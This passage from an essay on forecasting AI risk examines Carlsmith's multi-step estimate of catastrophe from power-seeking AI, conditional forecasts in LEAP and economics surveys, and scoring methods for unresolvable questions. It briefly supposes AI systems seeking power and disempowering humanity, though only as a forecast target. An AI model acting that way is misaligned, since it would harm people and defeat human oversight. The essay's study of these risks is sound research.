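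The other mistake is to judge each step as if the earlier ones were still in doubt. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a 95% chance if it is hard and a 35% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each step is 65% likely, and multiplying the six gives 7.5%. The correct probability that all six happen is 37%, because if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the other steps more likely. A careful forecaster would put the second step at 79% if the first happens, and the third at 88% if the first two happen.

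Defenders of the method can reply that these are mistakes in using it. The formula requires each probability to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and following it gives the right product. Carlsmith also states that his figure leaves out disasters that don't centre on power-seeking AI, such as AI giving the wrong people power. So the critics' point about other routes is a good reason not to quote 5% as the total risk from AI, but it doesn't show that 5% is too low for the scenario he describes.

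To check whether the number of steps had influenced him, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three: such systems become feasible by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The result was again about 5%. He doubts that this does much to protect him from framing effects, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six steps. He is right to doubt it, because a person who already has 5% in mind can easily choose three numbers that produce it.

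Tversky and Kahneman warn that a detailed story with plausible causes can seem more probable than its outcome alone, so someone who judges a whole AI takeover scenario at once, without dividing it into steps, may put its probability too high. They add that people tend to judge an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, as more likely than one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing, even when the two are equally probable. This could lower estimates of AI risk if people picture safety as a plan and disaster as its failure.

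The result also depends on which outcome is split into steps. If avoiding a catastrophe requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of avoiding it is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Someone who instead divides the catastrophe into six steps, each with an 80% chance, gets a 26% chance of catastrophe. The two calculations differ on whether disaster or safety requires more things to happen, and multiplying the probabilities can't show which assumption is right.

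The 2023 ESPAI asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power, the trait related to one of Carlsmith's steps, was the only one for which the median answer was below an even chance. This tells us little about the step itself, which concerns power-seeking that causes great damage by 2070. None of ESPAI's three extinction questions divided the event into steps, so they can't show whether doing so would lower researchers' estimates. A split-sample experiment could test this by asking some people to estimate the whole scenario at once and others to estimate three or six steps. Running it first on events that resolve within a year would also show which group was more accurate.

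## Questions that assume a hypothetical future

In Carlsmith's six-step argument, every probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Each is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event happens. Several recent surveys ask for such forecasts directly. They describe a possible future of AI, tell respondents to assume it happens, and ask what would follow.

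### From a premise to a probability

For an outcome A and a premise B, the definition is

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose Farah sees a 20% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, and a 2% chance of both rapid progress and an AI catastrophe this century. Her probability of a catastrophe given rapid progress is 2% divided by 20%, or 10%. This figure covers only the futures in which rapid progress occurs. The division is undefined when the probability of rapid progress is zero, so a forecaster who is certain that rapid progress is impossible can enter a number but can't derive it from their beliefs.

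Respondents usually answer a conditional question by imagining that the premise is true, working out what else would then probably be true, and judging the outcome in that world. Hardly anyone calculates the answer by dividing one probability by another. It is easy to forget to work out what else would be true and to imagine today's world with better AI, but that answers a different question. If AI can outdo skilled people at most work by 2030, investors have presumably kept paying for it, no war has cut off the supply of chips, and governments haven't halted the largest projects.

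### Catastrophe with slow and with rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people at today's population, within five years. Forecasters answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work.

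| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute's headline finding is that rapid progress goes with a roughly fivefold increase in the risk. This holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. That larger multiple comes from a difference of less than one percentage point, so it isn't necessarily more alarming. It is also sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If the median for slow progress had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the multiple would have been five as well, and few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

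The 2030 question is also awkward because its premise describes AI at the end of 2030, so a catastrophe by then would have to come before the premised level of AI or arrive with it. A disaster that killed 800 million people in 2029 would probably also disrupt AI development, so assuming rapid progress makes such a disaster somewhat less likely. The 2100 question has the opposite problem, because its premise covers less than five years of AI progress and leaves the next seventy unspecified. The 2% forecast for a slow start therefore includes futures in which AI overtakes people in 2040.

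The median answer can be five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress even if most experts see a smaller increase. Suppose three experts answer 1%, 2% and 8% for slow progress and, in the same order, 10%, 4% and 16% for rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in LEAP, but two of the three experts think rapid progress would only double the risk.

The institute avoided this problem when it compared AI with other dangers. It also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause, and the median expert gave these a 15% probability by 2100 if progress is rapid. It then calculated AI's share of the total for each person and took the median of those shares, which was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Some experts gave a high share because they found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part. Those who gave a lower share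 thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial.

### Why the gap is not the effect of faster progress

Futures with rapid AI progress would differ from futures with slow progress in other ways too, so a forecast that a catastrophe is five times as likely with rapid progress doesn't imply that speeding up AI would make one five times as likely. Suppose governments are equally likely to regulate AI strictly or loosely, and a forecaster believes the following.

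| Regulation | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is slow | Risk if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Loose | 80% | 6% | 12% |

This forecaster believes rapid progress doubles the risk under either strict or loose regulation. But four-fifths of the futures with rapid progress have loose regulation, so the overall risk with rapid progress is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12%, or 10%. Four-fifths of the futures with slow progress have strict regulation, so the overall risk with slow progress is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%. The forecaster would correctly give LEAP's two medians for 2100 while believing that speed by itself only doubles the risk. The rest of the gap arises because rapid progress is evidence of loose regulation.

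In the same wave, the median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because the company had already released them.

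Other differences between the scenarios could make the effect of speed look smaller than it is. In LEAP's scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it performs about as reliably as a human professional. A respondent could infer that developers in the rapid scenario have learned to make AI do what people ask, which should reduce the risk.

Answers about cybercrime suggest that respondents use the premise as a clue. The median expert expected the losses Americans report to the FBI for 2026 to total $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Since AI progress in 2029 can't cause fraud in 2026, respondents must have inferred that a world on course for rapid progress would already have more capable AI, and more fraud, in 2026.

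In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists about catastrophe agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for governments and society to adapt, so the experts probably attribute at least part of the gap to speed itself. A rough calculation supports this. With rapid progress, the medians leave about 5% for catastrophes unrelated to AI (15% minus 10%). With slow progress, a 2% risk from AI that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5%. If respondents had imagined the rapid future as generally more reckless or warlike, the risk unrelated to AI should have been higher there. This is weak evidence, because combining medians this way doesn't necessarily give the median risk unrelated to AI.

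Although the answers would still be guesses, a survey could ask about the effect of faster progress more directly by specifying why progress speeds up. For example, respondents could assume that a chance discovery next month makes AI training far cheaper, with every government policy as it stands today.

A comparison also needs the same kind of figure for both futures. China and Russia are the only two of the world's ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit classes as authoritarian. With no premise about AI, the median expert expected that count to be about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would be at least four. The first figure is a middle estimate and the second is the chance of an unusually bad outcome, so they don't show how much the premise changed the forecasts. An expert who expects the count to stay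 at two might have given four or more a 15% chance even without the premise.

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the same kind of premises to good outcomes in LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July 2026. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Experts expect life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one. Their forecasts of life satisfaction barely change in either case.

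For the rapid future, the two waves forecast a life expectancy of 95 in 2100 and a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe will have killed a tenth of humanity. These forecasts look strange together but are compatible, because a median is the middle of the outcomes that a person considers possible, and a 10% chance of disaster hardly moves it. For the same reason, the median life expectancy reveals almost nothing about the danger, and someone who saw only the tenth wave would get a much more optimistic impression of the same future.

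### Checking that the answers fit together

If a set of scenarios covers every possibility without overlapping, a person's overall probability must be the average of their conditional ones, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is:

P(A) = P(A given slow) × P(slow) + P(A given moderate) × P(moderate) + P(A given rapid) × P(rapid)

Suppose Gita puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress, 4% with moderate progress and 10% with rapid progress. (The 2% and 10% are LEAP's medians, and the rest is invented.) She gives the scenarios probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%. Her overall risk should be 0.8% + 1.8% + 1.5%, or 4.1%. If she answers 7% when asked about the overall risk without a scenario, she has to change that answer, the scenario probabilities or the risks within each scenario to be consistent. If she answers 12%, changing only the scenario probabilities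 can't make her answers consistent, because a weighted average of the three risks can't exceed 10%.

Group medians can fail the check even if every member passes it. The next example has only two scenarios, and each person's overall risk follows exactly from their other three answers.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 80% | 1% | 10% | 8.2% |
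| Ivo | 10% | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Jun | 20% | 8% | 9% | 8.2% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 10% | 8.2% |

Applying the formula to the medians gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%, less than half the true median of 8.2%, even though nobody in the group has made a mistake. Each median comes from whoever is in the middle on that question, and no single person gave all four median answers. Whether a survey's published medians fit the formula is therefore poor evidence of whether its respondents were confused.

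The same caution applies when readers convert a conditional forecast into an ordinary one. LEAP's experts gave a median 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Assuming such an event happens, they gave even odds that it comes by 2035. For one person with both beliefs, the chance of an event by 2035 would be half of 62%, or 31%. But the median of the experts' answers to that question could differ noticeably.

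Unlike its readers, the people who run a survey can check each person's answers for contradictions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts of economic growth and other quantities, first without assuming any scenario and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They looked for contradictions and invited the experts to correct them. If a person's overall forecast still lay outside the range of their three scenario forecasts, the researchers removed that person's answers about that quantity.

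About a third of the public failed this undemanding test, giving answers such as 2% growth under every scenario but 3% overall. Only 261 of the 401 public respondents remained in the main results on growth. Of the 69 economists, 64 remained, but unlike the public, they had a chance to correct their answers. Still, the checks changed the published medians very little. For growth up to 2030 with rapid progress, the economists' median moved from 3.5% to 3.3%.

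### What economists expect from rapid progress

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Besides the economists and the public, it included 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations and 38 superforecasters. The median forecasts for yearly US economic growth in the five years before 2050 were as follows:

| Group | No premise | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
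|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economy grew by 2.4% a year in the five years before 2025, so the forecasts with no premise roughly continue the recent trend. The conditional forecasts help explain why. Economists on average gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. For an economist with the group's typical views, growth without rapid progress would have to be about 2.3% to give an overall forecast of 2.5%. The possibility of rapid progress then adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall forecast, partly because economists think it is unlikely and partly because they expect it to raise growth by only about one point. They were also very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario, with a typical range of 1% to 7%.

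If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of this fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI. When the question assumed nothing about AI progress, economists already expected a fall to 58.3%, largely because the population is ageing. Attributing the further fall to 55% to AI assumes that the rapid-progress future differs from the expected one only in its AI. If benefits were also more generous in that future, for instance, some people would leave work because they could afford to.

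Conditional questions are particularly useful for finding out why people disagree. For example, two economists might forecast overall growth of 2.4% and 4%, though both expect 2% if AI progress isn't rapid. They might both expect 6% growth if progress is rapid, but the first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the second a 50% chance. Or they might both give it a 20% chance, but the first expects it to bring 4% growth and the second 12%. News about AI's abilities should bring their forecasts closer together in the first case, but in the second they would go on disagreeing however clearly AI advanced.

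When Karger and colleagues divided the experts' disagreement about the long run in this way, most of it was about AI's economic effects. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. The finding probably holds for AI up to 2030, but its meaning is less clear for forecasts about 2050, because the scenarios stop in 2030. If one economist expects AI to keep improving quickly after that and another expects it to stall, they disagree about AI's abilities, but the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economic effects. The scenarios also describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so disagreements about regulation and adoption fall into the same category.

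### A premise that had already come true

Long scenarios give respondents a lot to imagine. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* used much narrower premises, such as a score on a single test. In it, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that by early 2026 AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test.

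If one person estimated the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the premise is true, they could think the premise at most 20% likely (0.3% divided by 1.5%), even if they saw no risk when it is false. This fits the experts' other answers, since most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But in tests by the institute and the research group SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

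Now that the capability has arrived, it is reasonable for the experts to raise their estimate above 0.3%, but they would have to think again about how far, rather than adopt their conditional forecast of 1.5%. A conditional forecast commits a person to that number only if they learn that the premise is true and learn nothing else, and in practice they learn much more. An expert who thought the capability was years away may have imagined a world in which AI had advanced greatly in every area, and judged the risk in that world. The capability actually arrived in a model that the same expert might have found less impressive in other ways.

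*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the estimate rose to 1.5% under several different assumed LLM capabilities.

If respondents give the same number under quite different premises, they may be reacting less to the particular capability than to a general sense that AI is further along than they had thought.

The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% when they assumed only that AI had greatly widened the group of people with a relevant laboratory skill. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, when they also assumed that AI companies had protected their models against misuse and that the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen orders. Here too, part of the drop may come from what the premise implies, since a society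 that has passed such a law is probably more careful about disease in other ways.

Researchers can sometimes compare conditional answers with what people say once the outcome is known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a randomised trial of whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 1.3% if half the participants succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did. In the actual trial, about 5% of participants with AI succeeded, which was lower than most forecasters had predicted and no better than the rate without AI.

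Consistent forecasters should then have lowered their estimates or kept them the same. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is mildly reassuring about the direction of conditional forecasts, but it is little help in judging their size, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point is close to the smallest that people can express.

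### How much progress counts as slow

A conditional forecast can't be clearer than its premise. Murphy and colleagues give the full text of LEAP's three scenarios, each of which describes what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI can match a human professional's reliability, at least roughly, at the same cost or less, whether or not anyone uses it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
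|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |
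| Self-driving cars | None can drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |

Even the slow scenario includes substantial progress beyond the AI of 2025, when LEAP began, and none of the scenarios has AI stagnating. The paper's summary describes slow progress as a plateau close to current levels, with few improvements, which wrongly suggests that the panel was offered stagnation as an option.

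In November 2025 a critic on an online forum called this a major flaw, arguing that the slowest option was already extremely ambitious and that labelling it "slow" would lead respondents to treat that much progress as the minimum. As evidence, the critic later cited Metaculus forecasters, who didn't expect household robots of roughly this kind until mid-2032 even though the critic considered them optimistic about AI. The dispute began over a question about what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but it matters for every forecast that uses the scenarios as premises.

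One of the paper's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so someone who expects stagnation can choose slow progress as the closest of the three. The instructions also acknowledged that AI might advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others. The author added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists had taken the opposite view to the critic's, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

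The reply about "best matching" answers the logical part of the objection by making the three scenarios cover every possibility, which the check on overall probabilities requires. But it also makes the premises vaguer. Suppose Kofi thinks stagnation and the slow scenario as written are equally likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% in the first and 3% in the second. He should answer 2% if he reads "slow" as everything closest to that scenario, and 3% if he takes the text literally. A published median doesn't show which reading most people used.

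The problem is worse for the "rapid" scenario, which has to cover everything from the scenario as written to AI far beyond any human ability. The most extreme cases may account for much of the risk. The author wrote that the original question wasn't designed to capture extreme possibilities and wouldn't be a good guide to them. That is a fair defence of a question about which scenario is most likely, but it is also a reason for caution about using similar scenarios to ask whether a tenth of humanity will die.

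The critic is probably right that the labels and the missing option influence answers, but the size of the influence is unknown. Adding a fourth scenario for stagnation wouldn't measure it cleanly, because respondents tend to give scenarios similar shares. An even split gives a third to the slowest of three scenarios, but a half to the two slowest of four. The two slowest would therefore probably get more combined than the slowest did in the original list, even among people who had never found that list misleading.

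The economics survey used the same scenarios, but it may also have influenced respondents by showing them an earlier panel's forecasts before they gave their probabilities. The panel had expected 47.9% of experts to choose moderate progress, and the economists' average probability for it was 47.4%. The match may be a coincidence, since the economists' figures for slow and rapid progress were each more than eight points away from the panel's.

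The author said that LEAP was running its own tests of framing and would publish more about them. The institute's reports on the ninth and tenth waves don't include any results from these tests. A useful test would keep three options and change one thing at a time. Half the panel could see the scenarios labelled A, B and C instead of slow, moderate and rapid, and another random half could see a slow scenario without the household robots. If neither change affected the forecasts of catastrophe, the dispute over what to call slow would matter much less.

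## Scoring answers when the outcome may never be known

It takes effort to imagine a world with rapid AI progress and estimate the danger in it. Forecasting tournaments usually encourage effort by paying the most accurate forecasters, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 this decade. Organisers can instead reward people for predicting what other people will say. Such a forecast, called a metaprediction, can differ a lot from what the same person believes about AI.

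### Why honesty pays when the outcome is known

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A person who believes the event has probability p expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only q, the probability she reports, and her expected score is lowest when q equals p, the probability she believes. Suppose Lena thinks an event has a 30% chance. She expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 30%, and 0.25 if she reports 10% or 50%.

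Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper. If organisers used the plain difference instead of its square, Lena would expect a score of 0.42 for answering 30% and only 0.30 for answering 0%, so she would expect to do better by denying a risk she considers substantial.

Even a proper rule can give people little reason to be careful about small probabilities. Someone who believes a risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports zero worsens their expected Brier score by only one millionth. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so an answer of zero brings an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

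Both rules need an outcome, but organisers don't have to be sure of observing it. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and notes that proper scoring still works when verification is possible but not certain. If scientists may repeat only one of ten experiments, they can still pay people to forecast all ten results. A small chance of a check lowers the expected reward but doesn't change which answer earns the most.

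This holds only if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the outcome. With extinction it does, because a forecast can be checked only if extinction doesn't happen, which is why the Metaculus question can only resolve as "no". A forecaster who wants the prize then needs to minimize only the second term of the expected score, (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Lehmann gives a more ordinary example, in which a company asks an adviser how likely it is to go bankrupt this quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards.

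### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against those of other skilled forecasters instead of against the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Organisers can therefore pay within days, even for a question about 2100.

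Forecasters could win with any answer they all share, so the method has to give them a reason to look for the true one. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, find an estimate of 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million through serious modelling. They win only if all three agree. Any of the three numbers could become the shared answer, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, and that modelling always leads to 500 million, then only that answer can win.

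The XPT's median expert put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did, which makes it hard to believe that careful work on AI questions always leads to the same estimate. When careful people disagree this much, a forecaster who wants the prize has to predict the other team's mistakes as well as the truth.

Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. If α is the weight she gives to the truth and π the weight she gives to the prize, her best answer is

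[α × (her estimate of the truth) + π × (her estimate of the others' average)] / (α + π)

A forecaster reports honestly if she expects the others to be right on average. But suppose Mateo puts a risk at 10% and expects the other team to say 4%. If the prize for matching them matters three times as much to him as the truth, he will answer 5.5%, and a bigger prize would move his answer further from 10%.

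The proposed remedy is to recruit forecasters with such good records that none of them expects the others to be biased. Weak forecasters would do particular harm because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, strong forecasters would correctly predict the weak ones' answers and give the same answers themselves.

People might also ignore a fact they expect the other team to miss. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This estimate is optimistic, because whoever finds the fact must persuade enough teammates to move the median. Organisers can discourage laziness and cheating by requiring visible contributions to team discussions and keeping team membership anonymous.

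In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about end-of-month outcomes such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes for accuracy, the second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group, so the first two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. On a secondary measure that covered each person's whole range of estimates, the panel group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the lottery group.

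Lehmann objects that the participants were predicting superforecasters, not their peers. They could assume that the panel knew more than they did, so looking for the true answer was a good way to win. Two teams of AI experts would have less reason to treat each other's median as a substitute for the truth.

The same paper describes a trial on questions that nobody could resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They also estimated deaths under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies, assuming in each case that the government acted immediately and everything else stayed the same. A question worded this way is directly about a policy's effect, unlike an ordinary conditional question.

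The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But both teams could draw on the same published models, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Their combined median estimate for the year was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings had little effect, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the most effective single policy. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, differing from it by about 15% on average.

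In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend "shadowing", which means asking each person for both their own forecast and a prediction of the other team's median on every long-range question. They would trust the predictions of the other team's median only where these proved useful, for example by reducing noise or helping to predict events that can be checked. Asking for both numbers also lets anyone see when they differ.

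### The Bayesian truth serum

Paying people to agree discourages them from using unusual knowledge. Lehmann describes a game in which two players win if they give a photograph the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, instead rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

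Respondents choose one answer from a list and predict what share of all respondents will choose each answer. A person who chose answer k receives a score of

log(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j log(y_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of people who chose answer j, y_j is this person's prediction of that share, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The sum after it is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

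Suppose 100 AI researchers are asked whether any current AI system has subjective experience, and 30 say yes. Those who say yes predict that 40% of the group will say yes, and those who say no predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 20% for "yes" and 77% for "no", so "yes" is more common than predicted and "no" is less common. The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Answer | Reward for surprise | Penalty for prediction | Total |
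|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| No | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

The people who said no would have done better by saying yes, but they had no reason to expect this. They thought 85% of the group would say no, and that those who said yes would predict only 60% for "no". If so, the average prediction for "no" would have been about 81%, and "no" would have been the surprisingly common answer. The people who said yes could reason the same way about "yes". The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

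This reasoning holds only if everyone starts from the same beliefs and differs only because they have seen different evidence. Lehmann notes that published data often show respondents starting from very different beliefs, and researchers who disagree about what consciousness is probably do too. The original method also requires many respondents and a fixed list of answers, so a survey on extinction would have to offer ranges such as "below 1%" instead of asking for a number. Even if all these conditions hold, the scores in the example depend only on opinions, so they could encourage researchers to answer sincerely about conscious AI, but a high score for "yes" wouldn't mean that "yes" was right.

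People can also earn as much from false answers as from honest ones if enough of them coordinate. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online participants played repeated rounds of peer prediction, a related method. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people who received a flat fee were more truthful.

Most studies of the truth serum tell participants that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining the scoring formula. This seems to make people more honest. In one experiment, people making a hypothetical choice said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay donated 44%. Among those told that honesty would be rewarded, the hypothetical figure was 47%. But this shows only the effect of the promise, which may be false if other people answer dishonestly, and doesn't test the formula itself. Lehmann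 concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using these mechanisms in science, policy or business.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last forecast in a sequence as a substitute for the truth. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. If the chance of closing is 5% each time, the market lasts 20 forecasts on average. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

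If a person changes the forecast from q₀ to q₁ and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r log(q₁ / q₀) + (1 − r) log[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]

Suppose the previous forecast is 20% and Nadia changes it to 30%. With natural logarithms, she gains 0.08 if the final forecast is 40% and loses 0.03 if it is 20%. If she repeats the 20%, she gets nothing regardless of the final forecast, so people can't make money by copying the previous forecast.

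The final forecaster has seen everyone else's answers and so should be the best informed. Nadia might exaggerate to influence that person, because agreeing on a confident forecast pays better than agreeing on an uncertain one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, if everyone else is honest, honesty is her best strategy once enough people with independent information answer between her and the final forecaster. The last few people have too few people after them for this to work, so they get a flat fee.

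The proof assumes perfectly rational forecasters who start from the same beliefs and each have some evidence of their own. The assumption about evidence may be roughly true for a question about local flooding, where every resident has seen a different street. For a question about extinction from AI, most participants would have read the same arguments, so the fiftieth might know hardly anything that the first didn't. The final forecaster also has no financial reason to think hard, even though everyone else's payment depends on that forecaster's answer.

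Astral Codex Ten suggests a chain of markets for distant questions, such as whether the United States will have a larger economy than China in 2100. Traders in 2095 would bet on the outcome, traders in 2090 on the 2095 price, and so on back to the present. Nobody would have to wait more than about five years for their money, and the actual outcome would still settle the last market. But if the question were about extinction, traders in the last market who cared only about money would again set the price at zero. Traders five years earlier would predict that price, and the error would carry back to today's market.

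### Letting a judge or a panel decide

A simpler method is to wait and let someone decide what happened. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about how much computation the largest AI training run will have used by various dates, which would be settled by a "resolution council's" best estimate. This is reasonable for a number that exists but that companies may keep secret. Whether AGI exists is harder to judge, because people disagree about what the word means.

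The XPT left that decision to one person. It asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, would affirm by certain years that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports these medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
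| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Forecasters had to predict AI progress, Bostrom's standards and his willingness to make the statement. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 77 in 2050, yet the superforecasters' median rises most after that year. They can't have given much weight to the chance that he would die first. They may have assumed that someone would replace him, or answered as though the question were about AGI itself.

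There is some evidence that the forecasters distinguished between the two questions. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Superforecasters who took that survey and had also answered the question about Bostrom had given a median chance of 21% that he would affirm that AGI existed by 2050, and 74.9% by 2100. Experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2070, after giving Bostrom's affirmation a 45.5% chance by 2050. The survey's definition of AGI required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation of the world, and forecasters may have expected Bostrom to accept something less. But far fewer people had answered the question about Bostrom (about 30 superforecasters, compared with 78 in the survey), and the survey did not reward accuracy.

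Having a panel judge the outcome makes the score depend less on any one person's views. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

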